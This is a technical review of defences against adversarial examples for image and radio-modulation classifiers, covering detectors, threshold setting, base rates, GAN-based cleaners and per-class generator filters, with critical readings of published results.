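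The test used only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet the classifier is right only 61% of the time, so the test left out more than a third of clean images. A detector that checks the predicted class will probably reject many of those. Rejecting them may be welcome, since the classifier mislabels them anyway, but the system's rejection rate on clean images would be higher than the reported false-alarm rates. The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the detector, and one who did could defeat it on every image if allowed a large enough perturbation.

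### One detector for each class

An AC-GAN covers all classes with one discriminator. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, instead train K binary detectors for K classes. Detector h_k learns to accept real members of class k and refuse altered members of other classes, by minimising

E over x not in k of [ max over δ of loss(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + E over x in k of [ loss(h_k(x), 1) ]

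The maximum is taken over every δ within the bound, and PGD approximates it. PGD plays the role of a GAN's generator. It turns an image of another class into the most convincing fake example of class k that the bound allows, and the detector learns to reject it.

The classifier predicts a class for each input, and only that class's detector checks the input. Alternatively, the detectors can replace the classifier. All K of them score the input, the highest score determines the class, and the system rejects the input if that score is too low. The second version detected adversarial inputs better on MNIST, but it runs K networks for every input.

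Yin and colleagues trained and tested their detectors against attackers who knew about them. The first two of the ten CIFAR-10 detectors had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.96 under a 40-step attack, and a 500-step attack barely lowered them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, the attacker needed an average L2 change of 5.65 on MNIST to get every attack through, compared with 3.68 for the best earlier detector. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 1.5 and 1.1. They describe the amount of computation required as a major drawback and suggest sharing computation between detectors.

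Including adversarial examples in the training matters. Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, trained an ordinary GAN on each MNIST digit and used its discriminator to screen images before they entered a training set. Each discriminator was trained only on its own digit and its generator's imitations. Most still gave their own digit the highest scores, but the one for 4 scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s. All ten discriminators caught every altered image of their own digit at ε = 0.3.

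### How much easier is detection than classification?

Detectors that reject altered inputs have a poor record. Many researchers turned to them because refusing an altered input seems easier than classifying it correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, re-examined ten detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker was unaware of them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has only a limited advantage. Suppose a system labels a clean input x correctly and, for every change up to size ε, either refuses the result or labels it correctly. It can then be turned into a classifier that never refuses and withstands changes up to ε/2:

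1. Run the system on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the altered input for any point it accepts, and use the label of that point.

The search must succeed, because x itself lies within the search radius of ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any point found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system labels it correctly. The search may be too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does, so a detector that implies a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness deserves suspicion.

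The reported results of 12 out of 14 published detectors imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One of the 12 is the per-class design of Yin and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 results imply at least 90% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.85, where the best classifier reached 66%. It is much more likely that the attacks used to test these detectors were too weak than that the detectors were an unnoticed breakthrough. Detection still has a real benefit under the theorem, since a detector can cover perturbations twice as large as a classifier can.

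### Setting the threshold

The builder can set a threshold without knowing anything about the attacks. The builder first decides what share of clean inputs the system may reject. If that share is 5%, the builder scores, say, 10,000 clean inputs not used in training, ranks them from most to least suspicious, and sets the threshold at the score of the 500th. The builder can then run attacks against that threshold to measure the detection rate for each one.

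Smutny instead set the threshold at the average score of clean images, which rejects roughly half of them if the scores are evenly spread. That is tolerable when a person can review the rejected training images, but not when users are waiting for answers.

When the threshold is set to keep false alarms low, a detector can catch a much smaller share of adversarial inputs than readers might expect from its AUC. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports detection rates for altered film reviews at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Depending on the attack and the threshold, the detector caught between 34% and 90% of the altered reviews in one dataset and between 32% and 67% in another.

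The false-alarm rate can also shift after the threshold is set. *PASA* (2024), which describes a detector for images, sets thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on one set of images and measures the actual rates on another, because the target and actual rates are unlikely to match. The shift could be much larger for a radio filter used on a new channel. With one detector per class, a shared threshold may also reject inputs from some classes far more often than others. Yin and colleagues used a shared threshold in their tests but recommend a separate one for each class in practice.

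### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a filter detects 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms. Out of a million inputs:

- 1,000 are attacks, and the filter refuses 900 of them.
- 999,000 are clean, and the filter refuses 49,950 of them.

Only 900 of the 50,850 refused inputs are attacks, or 1.8%. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

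p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

A perfect detection rate would raise the share of refusals that are attacks only to 2.0%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still have no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on detecting malicious computer commands, reports far more false alarms than expected and warns that they can hide true alarms from analysts.

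A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.88. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% of cases were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

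The share of attacks varies, though. While a jammer is active, half of the inputs might be adversarial, and then 95% of the same filter's refusals would be correct. A sudden rise in refusals is therefore better evidence of an attack than any single refusal.

### When refusing is the better choice

In the example, the filter refuses about 55 clean inputs for every attack it stops. It is worth using if a successful attack does more than 55 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is plausible if a wrong answer would open a locked door and a refusal would only call a guard. Refusal also makes sense when a perturbation is so large that cleaning can't recover the content, as with the Fashion-MNIST images under FGSM.

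In other settings, refusing an input is itself harmful. A car approaching a sign must still act if its system refuses to classify the sign, and an attacker may even want the system to refuse. Yin and colleagues and Tramèr both count any refusal of an altered input as a success for the defence, so a jammer that blocks every transmission by triggering refusals would not lower the robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use a form of rejection for radio signals that needs no GAN, but it has the same limitation.

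False alarms do less harm if the system returns an answer instead of rejecting the input. *AdvQDet* (2024) detects attackers who send many similar queries and returns a stored earlier prediction, so a false alarm has little effect on an ordinary user. Wang and colleagues replace the suspect answer with the class to which the AC-GAN discriminator gives the highest probability. This gave the right class for 82% to 83% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks that the detector caught on CIFAR-10. Ruling out the classifier's original answer raised the figure by one or two percentage points. But when attacks are rare, most suspect inputs are clean and the original answer is usually right, so ruling it out would turn nearly every false alarm into an error.

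## Cleaning in a single pass, and training one generator per attack

A rejected input gets no answer, and Defense-GAN's search may take a thousand or more passes through the generator. A single-pass cleaner avoids both problems by mapping the altered input directly to a cleaned version. It is usually trained on pairs of clean inputs and their attacked copies. The cleaner is still the generator of a GAN, because it trains against a discriminator, but it starts from an image instead of a latent vector.

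### APE-GAN

An early example comes from Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, short for "adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN". They attacked each training image x with FGSM to get x′, then trained the generator G to turn x′ back into x by minimising

0.7 · (average over pixels of (G(x′) − x)²) + 0.3 · (1 − log D(G(x′)))

The first term is the distance between the cleaned image and the original. Used alone, it tends to produce blurred images. If several clean images could have led to the same x′, the lowest expected squared error comes from their average, which is blurred. The second, adversarial term is large when the discriminator D correctly classifies an image as cleaned, so it penalizes blurred images, which are easy to detect.

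The adversarial term may matter less than the name "GAN" suggests. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed a similar term from their own cleaner in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, accuracy fell only slightly.

The toy classifier from the first section shows both the appeal and the risk of training on pairs. FGSM with ε = 0.05 always changes a class A input by (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05). A cleaner trained on such pairs could learn to subtract that change and restore the original exactly in one step. But if the attacker doubles ε, the classifier's total falls from 0.2 to −0.5, and the cleaner raises it only to −0.15, so the input is still misclassified. The same correction would also move a clean class B input into class A by raising its total from −0.2 to 0.15. A real cleaner adjusts its correction to each input, but it also learns from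 the perturbations in its training set.

Shen and colleagues trained their filter on FGSM alone and tested it on several other attacks. DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 change that causes an error. JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner (CW) alter few pixels, but may alter each one a lot. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy without and with the filter.

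| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% → 98.8% | 90.1% → 89.7% | 77.1% → 76.0% |
| FGSM | 3.7% → 97.2% | 22.2% → 73.6% | 27.1% → 59.9% |
| DeepFool | 2.9% → 97.8% | 1.7% → 80.8% | 1.6% → 54.1% |
| CW, L2 | 0% → 98.5% | 0% → 69.5% | 0.3% → 73.9% |
| CW, L0 | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 53.1% | 0% → 70.6% |
| JSMA | 2.2% → 61.4% | 5.9% → 61.7% | 1.3% → 55.0% |

The classifier varied from attack to attack, so small differences between rows mean little. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the cleaner did worst against the two attacks that alter few pixels, which look least like FGSM. The ImageNet results don't show this pattern. All the attacks targeted only the classifier.

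### When the attack is new or stronger

The cleaner needs no search at run time, but the builder has to choose the training attacks in advance. Accuracy can fall even under a stronger version of the same attack. Shen and colleagues trained their MNIST cleaner at ε = 0.3, where it kept 97% accuracy under FGSM, but accuracy fell to 79% at ε = 0.4. Their CIFAR-10 cleaner, trained at ε = 0.1, had 74% accuracy at that strength, 55% at ε = 0.2 and 37% at ε = 0.4.

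Zhou, Liu and colleagues retrained APE-GAN on two versions of PGD and tested it more widely. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56% under one of those PGD versions and 40% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks not used in training. When they raised ε to 0.05, about 1.6 times the training value, accuracy under PGD dropped to 21%. Accuracy was 77%, the same as on clean images, under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was also not used in training and minimizes the size of its changes. An unfamiliar attack may therefore be easier to clean than a familiar one with a larger perturbation.

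Two papers report very different losses in clean accuracy. Shen and colleagues lost less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhou, Liu and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 92% to 77%. They used different classifiers and training attacks, and neither paper explains the gap, so anyone building such a filter has to measure the loss on their own system.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues also designed a cleaner meant to generalise better. Its encoder compresses the image into a set of features, and its decoder rebuilds a clean image from them. During training, an extra network learns to predict from the features which attack produced the image, while the encoder learns to make those predictions no better than chance. The features should therefore keep the content of the image and lose the traces of any particular attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92% on clean images and 61% under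 both AutoAttack and the version of PGD used in training.

The choice of training attacks still mattered. On MNIST, replacing one of the two PGD versions in training with an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values raised accuracy under the bending attack from 91% to 93%. It also raised accuracy from 74% to 84% under a third attack, which shifts brightness between neighbouring pixels and was in neither training set. Accuracy under the remaining PGD version fell from 98% to 96%.

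A cleaner can also take more than one pass. Yuan and He (2020), in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, first convert the image into frequency components and set the small ones to zero, which removes much of the perturbation along with some fine detail. A generator then restores the image over several rounds, with each output becoming part of the next input, and another network merges the successive versions. Two to four rounds are usually enough. They trained on PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, they report 92% accuracy on clean images and 88% to 90% under four white-box attacks, three of which they had not trained on.

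Those white-box figures have the same flaw as Defense-GAN's. The filter scored lower under black-box attacks, at 79% for FGSM and 83% for PGD, so the white-box attacks were probably not working properly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that attackers who compute gradients through APE-GAN, a single-pass cleaner, can defeat it almost completely. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that APE-GAN can even make an adversarially trained classifier less robust.

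Many newer cleaners use diffusion models. According to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), these need no training on the classifier's dataset. However, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists slowness as one of the main limitations of existing cleaning methods.

### Generators that compete to undo attacks

If one generator can't clean images from every attack well, a builder can train several and let each specialise. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Adversarial defenses via a mixture of generators*, did this without giving the generators information about which attack had produced an image. Their mixture divides the work by attack, unlike the radio mixture GAN of Shtaiwi and colleagues, which divides it by class.

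They split the MNIST training images into two halves. One half stays clean and supplies the discriminator's real examples, and the other supplies the images to attack. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick an attack at random and apply it to a batch of images.
2. Feed each altered image to all of the generators.
3. Score every output with the discriminator.
4. For each image, update only the generator with the highest score.
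5. Update the discriminator on the clean images and on the outputs of all the generators.

The generators together maximise

E over x′ of [ max over j of D(G_j(x′)) ]

where x′ is an altered image and G_j is generator number j. A generator that happens to be slightly better at undoing one attack wins more of those images, receives more updates on them and improves further. The risk is that one generator gets ahead early and wins everything. To reduce it, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk first train every generator for 10 epochs (passes through the data) to copy its input unchanged, so that they all start level. The competition then runs for 100 epochs.

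This method needs no pairs or class labels, but it lacks APE-GAN's distance term. The discriminator scores an output only on whether it looks like a clean digit, so a generator that turned an altered 4 into a convincing 9 would not be penalized. The only safeguard is that each generator is first trained to copy its input, so its outputs start out close to its inputs.

### Accuracy with one, three, five and nine attacks

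With one generator for each attack, accuracy after cleaning was between 93% and 99% for seven of the nine attacks, including 97.5% for FGSM and 93.5% for PGD. The other two attacks add uniform or Gaussian noise so heavy that people can't read the digits. Accuracy on these was 19% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Four of the nine attacks are random noise, so the set tests image repair broadly but is a less demanding test of security.

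To handle several attacks, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk used as many generators as there were attacks. They compared generators trained in competition with generators trained separately, each on one known attack. In both cases, the discriminator chose between the generators' outputs.

| Training | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, attack known | 94.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Competition | 84.4% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
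| Competition, starting from copies | 81.2% | 69.3% | 62.5% |

The drop from three attacks to five comes largely from uniform noise, one of the two added attacks. If the filter always picked the generator trained for the attack, and all attacks were equally common, its accuracy would be about 97%, 81% and 78%, judging by the single-attack results. The separately trained generators fell short of this by 2, 7 and 4 percentage points, which is roughly the accuracy lost when the discriminator chooses the wrong output. Generators trained in competition scored about another 10 points lower in each case.

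The figure for three attacks also varies widely between repeats. Two repeats of the competition gave 74% and 83%, and ten repeats starting from copies ranged from 61% to 84%. With nine attacks, the ten repeats stayed between 61% and 66%.

The generators specialised only partly. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk found that most of the nine were "generalists" that won images from many attacks. Some won only on the two heavy noise attacks, with varying success. The competition therefore separated readable images from unreadable ones more than one attack from another. They conclude from looking at the outputs that the generators approximately reverse most of the attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that cleaning rarely reverses a perturbation and mostly smooths it out, though the cleaners it describes are simple filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models.

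The tests used new images but the same attacks as in training, so they don't show how well the mixture handles an unfamiliar attack. All the reported accuracies are for altered images, but a filter in regular use would receive mostly clean ones.

### What the extra generators cost

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk also trained one large generator on all nine attacks. It had 333,697 weights, compared with 257,481 for the nine small ones together. Its accuracy was 66.7%, slightly higher than in any of the three competition runs, so splitting the work among nine networks did not improve accuracy. They argue that a mixture is still easier to inspect and that its parts can be reused. For example, a generator for a new attack could be added without retraining the others, although the discriminator would also have to score the new generator's outputs sensibly.

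Using the discriminator to select an output takes a lot of computation at run time, because every input has to pass through all nine generators and the discriminator has to score all nine outputs before the filter can pick the highest. The paper gives no timings, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. One small generator needs about 22 million multiplications per image and the discriminator about 10 million, so the full filter needs about 290 million. The large generator needs about 260 million and no discriminator. Both need far more than the classifier they protect, which is modeled on LeNet-5. The original LeNet-5 needs about 0.4 million.

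The nine generators can run in parallel on suitable hardware, and nine passes are still far fewer than the thousand or so in a Defense-GAN search. But each attack the builder adds requires another pass, and the list of possible attacks is open-ended.

Duplicating a generator can reduce training computation somewhat. Instead of teaching all nine generators to copy their input, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk taught one, duplicated it and set a random 5% of the weights in each duplicate to zero so that the duplicates would develop differently. This cut the computation in the initial stage to a ninth and left accuracy with nine attacks almost unchanged. But the main stage is ten times as long and runs every generator on every image, so duplicating saves less than a fifth of the total training computation, assuming a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

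### One generator per JPEG quality

A filter can avoid the selection problem by damaging the image in a way it can then repair. Stronger JPEG compression removes more of the perturbation, but it also leaves blocks and smears that confuse the classifier. *(Compress and Restore)N* (Ferrari, Becattini et al., 2022) follows the compression with a GAN trained to remove these marks.

The filter uses three such GANs, trained for JPEG quality settings of 20, 40 and 60, where lower numbers mean stronger compression. For each input, it draws a random setting between 20 and 60, compresses the image, and restores it with the GAN trained for the nearest setting. It then repeats the process, three times in the main tests. The setting determines which GAN to use, so each round takes only one generator pass.

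The training pairs are ordinary photographs and their compressed versions, with no adversarial images, so the filter can't overfit to a particular attack. It also works with any classifier without retraining.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the filter on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly. On clean images, accuracy was 98.8% with the filter and 99.4% with plain JPEG at quality 40. Under DeepFool, accuracy was 89% with the filter, 12% with JPEG alone and zero with no defence. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack, it was 97% with the filter, 52% with JPEG alone and 16% with no defence.

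The random choice of setting was essential. One attack was designed with knowledge of the filter and computed gradients as if the JPEG step left the image unchanged. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under this attack was 87% with random settings. With the setting fixed at 40, a closely related attack cut accuracy to 32%. The tests always used random settings and changing GANs together, so the results don't show how much the GANs add beyond the random settings.

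That related attack averages gradients over ten random runs of the filter, which should help it cope better with randomness. But against random settings, it did worse than the simpler attack and left accuracy at 91%. Ferrari and colleagues see this as a sign that switching between GANs makes averaging difficult. Ten runs may also have been too few, since three rounds with 41 possible whole-number settings each give about 69,000 combinations.

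### A radio filter that blends two answers

*Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines a detector with a single-pass cleaner for radio signals. Adversarial perturbations tend to add power at high frequencies, so the detector splits the signal into components from fast to slow, amplifies the fastest one and feeds the result to the classifier. A small network then turns the classifier's raw output scores into a suspicion score μ between 0 and 1.

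The cleaner's training loss has the same two parts as APE-GAN's, a squared distance and an adversarial term. After the generator produces a cleaned signal G(x), the filter computes the removed part, x − G(x), and adds random noise of the same power to G(x). This replaces an attack with random noise, but changes little if the removed part was ordinary channel noise.

The system has two classifiers. One, f_ori, trained on clean signals and receives the original input x. The other, f_adv, trained on attacked signals after cleaning and receives the cleaned input x_r. The final answer is a weighted average of their outputs:

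f(x) = (1 − μ) · f_ori(x) + μ · f_adv(x_r)

Suppose μ = 0.7, f_ori gives QPSK a probability of 0.9 and 8PSK 0.1, and f_adv gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The combined probability is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.41 for QPSK and 0.59 for 8PSK, so the system classifies the signal as 8PSK. A signal wrongly suspected of being adversarial is still classified, often correctly. The published algorithm cleans every signal, however low its score, so the detector saves no computation.

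Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the system on RML2016.10b, a dataset with ten modulation types, at an SNR of 10 dB and with perturbations weaker than the noise. At a medium perturbation strength (ε = 0.0015), their strongest attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points. Under that attack, the filter was 11 points more accurate than adversarial training and 15 points more accurate than a classifier trained on signals with added noise.

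On clean signals, the filter scored 99.6%, adversarial training 81.6% and training with noise 88.7%. This comparison favours the filter, because the test used only signals that the original classifier had labelled correctly. A system that returns the original classifier's answer whenever μ is low will score close to 100% on such signals. The test also excluded any signals that a retrained classifier would label correctly but the original one mislabelled.

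The attacks were all black-box, built on three other networks and transferred, and they were not adapted to the filter. The results also don't separate the GAN's contribution from the contributions of the detector and the second classifier. Amplifying the fast component improved detection only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.750 to 0.766 for the weakest perturbations. It also increased the time per signal from 1.5 to 2.3 milliseconds. In the *CorteXforge* recordings, about 37 stretches of 1,024 samples would arrive in 2.3 milliseconds.

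The generator covers all ten modulation types. It is small, with about 38,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues note that GANs that start from random numbers are prone to mode collapse, which led Shtaiwi and colleagues to train a separate GAN for each type. The generator of Zhang, Ma and colleagues starts from the received signal, which already carries most of the features of its modulation, so it doesn't have to produce each type from scratch.

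## Training one generator per class

When Shtaiwi and colleagues trained a single GAN on all four modulation types, it sometimes left out 16QAM. Their filter therefore uses four GANs, one each for BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM.

Training one generator per type of signal changes the classifier's role. Each generator produces only one type, so a filter that picks the generator whose output best matches the input has in effect picked a type before the classifier receives anything.

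### How the radio filter works

The filter handles signals in frames of 1,024 time steps, with two numbers per step. Each generator expands a latent vector into a frame through eight convolutional layers. Each discriminator has six convolutional layers, as does the classifier that the filter protects. The four GANs share no parameters. Each trains on clean frames of its own type, so training requires labelled data but no adversarial examples.

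When a signal r arrives, the filter looks for the generator i and the latent vector z that together minimise

||G_i(z) − r||²

This takes three steps:

1. Search each generator by gradient descent, from several random latent vectors, for its closest output to r.
2. Compare the four smallest distances and pick the generator with the lowest.
3. Pass that generator's closest output to the classifier.

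The search is the same projection Defense-GAN uses. The published update formula adds the gradient, which would increase the distance, so a working version has to subtract it. Shtaiwi and colleagues don't report how many steps or restarts they used.

Suppose that r is an 8PSK frame with an adversarial perturbation, and that the four searches end at these invented values:

| Generator | Smallest squared distance to r |
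|---|---|
| BPSK | 900 |
| QPSK | 441 |
| 8PSK | 400 |
| 16QAM | 625 |

The 8PSK generator has the closest match, so the classifier receives a clean-looking 8PSK frame and very probably labels it correctly. But the outcome depends on how well every search does. If the 8PSK search had got stuck at 460, the QPSK generator would have had the closest match, at 441, and the classifier would have received a clean-looking QPSK frame.

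If the searches always found the true minimum, a small perturbation could not change which generator is chosen. Moving the input by an L2 distance t changes its distance to any generator's range by at most t, so the choice stays the same unless t is at least half the gap between the two smallest distances. In the example, those distances are 20 and 21 before squaring, so a further change would need an L2 length of at least 0.5 to switch the choice. A change of that length spread evenly over the frame's 2,048 numbers alters each by about 0.011, roughly half the typical size of the noise at 30 dB if the signal has a power of 1. Defense-GAN has no comparable guarantee, because a small change in the input can make the nearest output jump to a different part of the range.

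### Why separate generators can help

A generator is a continuous function, so a small enough change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the output. The latent vectors usually come from a bell-shaped or uniform distribution, whose possible values form one connected region. A continuous function can't split a connected region into separate pieces, so the generator's range is connected too. If the real data come in separate pieces, a range that covers them all must also include outputs that lie between them.

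*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) illustrates this with data that take only two values, −2 and 2. The latent vector z is a single number between −1 and 1. A generator can output −2 when z is low and 2 when z is high, but it has to pass through every value in between. If it crosses between z = −0.05 and z = 0.05, 5% of its outputs are unlike any real data. A crossing ten times as steep would cut that to 0.5%, but steep functions are hard to learn, and the methods that stabilise GAN training discourage them.

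The generator can also produce fewer in-between outputs by ignoring part of the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that this trade-off is one cause of missing modes. It may be why the single radio GAN lost 16QAM. That happened only in some runs, though, so chance must also have played a part.

In-between outputs do more harm in a filter than in an image generator. Random sampling will rarely produce a one-in-a-million output, but a filter searches the generator's range and can return that output whenever it is the closest match. An attacker can steer the filter there. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, attacked Defense-GAN on the digits 3 and 5 and found that many of the images the filter passed to the classifier were ambiguous shapes that belonged to neither class.

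With one generator for −2 and another for 2, the combined range is two pieces with a gap between them. Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2020), in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data*, prove more generally that if the classes occupy closed sets that don't touch, any single continuous generator with an ordinary latent distribution has a positive probability of producing samples outside all of them. One generator per class can reproduce the data exactly, provided each can learn its own class.

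They also checked whether a set of generators does better than a single one only because it has more parameters. On CIFAR-10, ten small generators with 3.12 million parameters in total produced better images than one generator with 3.48 million. Encouraging parameter sharing among the ten improved the images further, but encouraging it too strongly made them worse. A conditional GAN did about as well as the single ordinary GAN. These experiments measured image quality and did not include adversarial attacks.

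Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) applied the argument to projection in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They tested it on points in a plane that formed two half-moons, three spirals or two concentric circles. They moved each test point off its curve by 0.2 and measured how far the search ended up from the original point. Giving each class its own region of latent space cut the average distance from 0.65 to 0.15 on the half-moons, from 1.52 to 0.44 on the spirals and from 0.70 to 0.18 on the circles.

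Their version still used one network, so the result supports separating the classes but not necessarily training a separate network for each. It also started a search in every class's region, whereas the ordinary version could start on the wrong curve and get stuck there. Some of the improvement probably came from these better starting points.

### Radio classes are not neatly separate

The proofs assume that classes are separate. Luzi and colleagues point out that MNIST violates this assumption because some handwritten 1s look like 7s. Modulation types violate it more thoroughly. Apart from a rotation, which the channel can add anyway, BPSK's two phases are among QPSK's four, and QPSK's four are among 8PSK's eight. Every QPSK frame is therefore also a possible 8PSK frame whose message happened to use only every other phase.

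With eight samples per symbol, a frame of 1,024 samples holds 128 symbols, and the chance that a random 8PSK message keeps to one set of four phases is about 1 in 10³⁸. A classifier can use this probability, but the nearest-generator rule compares only distances, not how likely each output is. A perfect 8PSK generator could therefore match any QPSK frame as closely as a perfect QPSK generator could. The rule works only if the 8PSK generator hasn't learned to produce such rare frames, so a more flexible generator could make the filter worse.

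Training a GAN for each type removes the connected-range problem between types, but not between different messages of the same type. Two QPSK frames with different messages don't blend into each other through other valid QPSK frames. For example, the point halfway between two neighbouring QPSK phases has only 71% of the normal amplitude, which no QPSK symbol has. A QPSK generator is also continuous, so if it covers both messages, its range must include these invalid blends.

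A generator can't learn every message individually because there are far too many. If the latent vector is short, even the right generator's closest frame will probably contain many wrong symbols, and those errors can add much more to the distance than a small perturbation does. The filter can still work if the right generator produces a closer frame than the others do, but Shtaiwi and colleagues report neither the length of their latent vector nor the distances their searches reached.

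### The classifier can rarely correct a wrong choice

Suppose the filter picks the QPSK generator for an 8PSK signal. The classifier then receives a QPSK frame and, if it works well, labels it QPSK. It has no access to the original signal or the other three distances, so it can't detect that the 8PSK generator's output was nearly as close. It gives the right answer only if the QPSK generator's output happens to look like 8PSK, or if it mistakes a QPSK frame for 8PSK.

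The filter therefore does most of the classifying. If it picks the right generator for a share s of signals, and the classifier labels a share c of the resulting frames correctly, the system's accuracy is roughly s · c. A classifier with 99% accuracy can't raise the system's accuracy much above s, and a weaker one lowers it. Shtaiwi and colleagues describe comparing distances as a way to determine the signal's true class.

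With this rule, an attack that exploits the classifier's particular weaknesses has to change the distances as well, but the system gives up the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) tested a similar rule without a separate classifier. They searched a conditional generator once for each class and chose the class with the best match. Their score also penalized unlikely latent vectors.

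Under black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3, their method scored 72% and 78% on Fashion-MNIST with two substitute models, compared with 48% and 59% for Defense-GAN. On clean images it scored 84%. The classifier that Anirudh and colleagues used on the same dataset reached 91.5%, so choosing by distance probably lowers clean accuracy by several points on images that are hard to reproduce. On MNIST, which is easier, the method scored 97.5% on clean images and about 96% under attack.

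Comparing raw distances also favours whichever generator is best trained. Suppose the 8PSK generator usually leaves a squared distance of 500 on clean 8PSK frames, while the QPSK generator leaves 300 on clean QPSK frames. A distance of 480 is then a good match for the 8PSK generator but a poor one for the QPSK generator. The published rule doesn't correct for this, but the builder could do so by dividing each distance by that generator's average on clean frames of its own type.

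### Analysis by synthesis

If the choice of generator decides the class, the classifier that follows it may be unnecessary. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already built a system without one, called analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) for each of the ten digits. A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector, so the decoder can serve as a generator.

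They give two reasons why projecting an input and then classifying it tends to fail. Many adversarial examples still look like normal data, so projection doesn't remove the perturbation, and the classifier behind the filter is as vulnerable as it was before. Their system instead asks how well each digit's VAE can explain the image. Up to a constant, the score for class y is

score_y(x) = max over z of [ −||G_y(z) − x||² / (2σ²) − ½||z||² ]

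The first term rewards a close match, and the second penalises latent vectors far from zero, which are rare under the VAE's assumed distribution. A smaller σ gives more weight to the match. The system picks the class with the highest score. One version first adjusts each class's score by between −4% and +6%.

An attacker could fool the encoder network, so Schott and colleagues use it only in training. At test time, they evaluate 8,000 random latent vectors for each digit and take 50 gradient steps from the best one. They also adjust how scores become probabilities, so that an image that fits none of the ten VAEs gets nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits. The radio filter has no such adjustment, so it would still assign a burst of noise to whichever generator was nearest.

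Schott and colleagues tested the system with many kinds of attack, including one designed for it that repeatedly moves the image a small step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. They report better robustness than any earlier MNIST model under L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, but the L∞ comparison depends on how much each pixel is allowed to change. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues did better at a limit of 0.3, but worse at 0.35, than a version of analysis by synthesis that turns every pixel black or white. Most successful adversarial examples looked partly like the wrong digit to people too, which suggests that the system relies on features that people also use.

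The stronger attack by Chen and colleagues seems to weaken the case for one generator per class. They reduced the task to telling 3s from 5s, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and measured the average L2 change their attack needed.

| Length of latent vector | Defense-GAN | Analysis by synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 4.85 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 4.14 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 3.90 |

Analysis by synthesis was easier to defeat at every length, even though it had a generator for each class and no separate classifier to fool. This comparison used VAEs against a GAN and covered only two digits, so we can't conclude from it which design is better, but it provides no evidence that separate generators are more robust.

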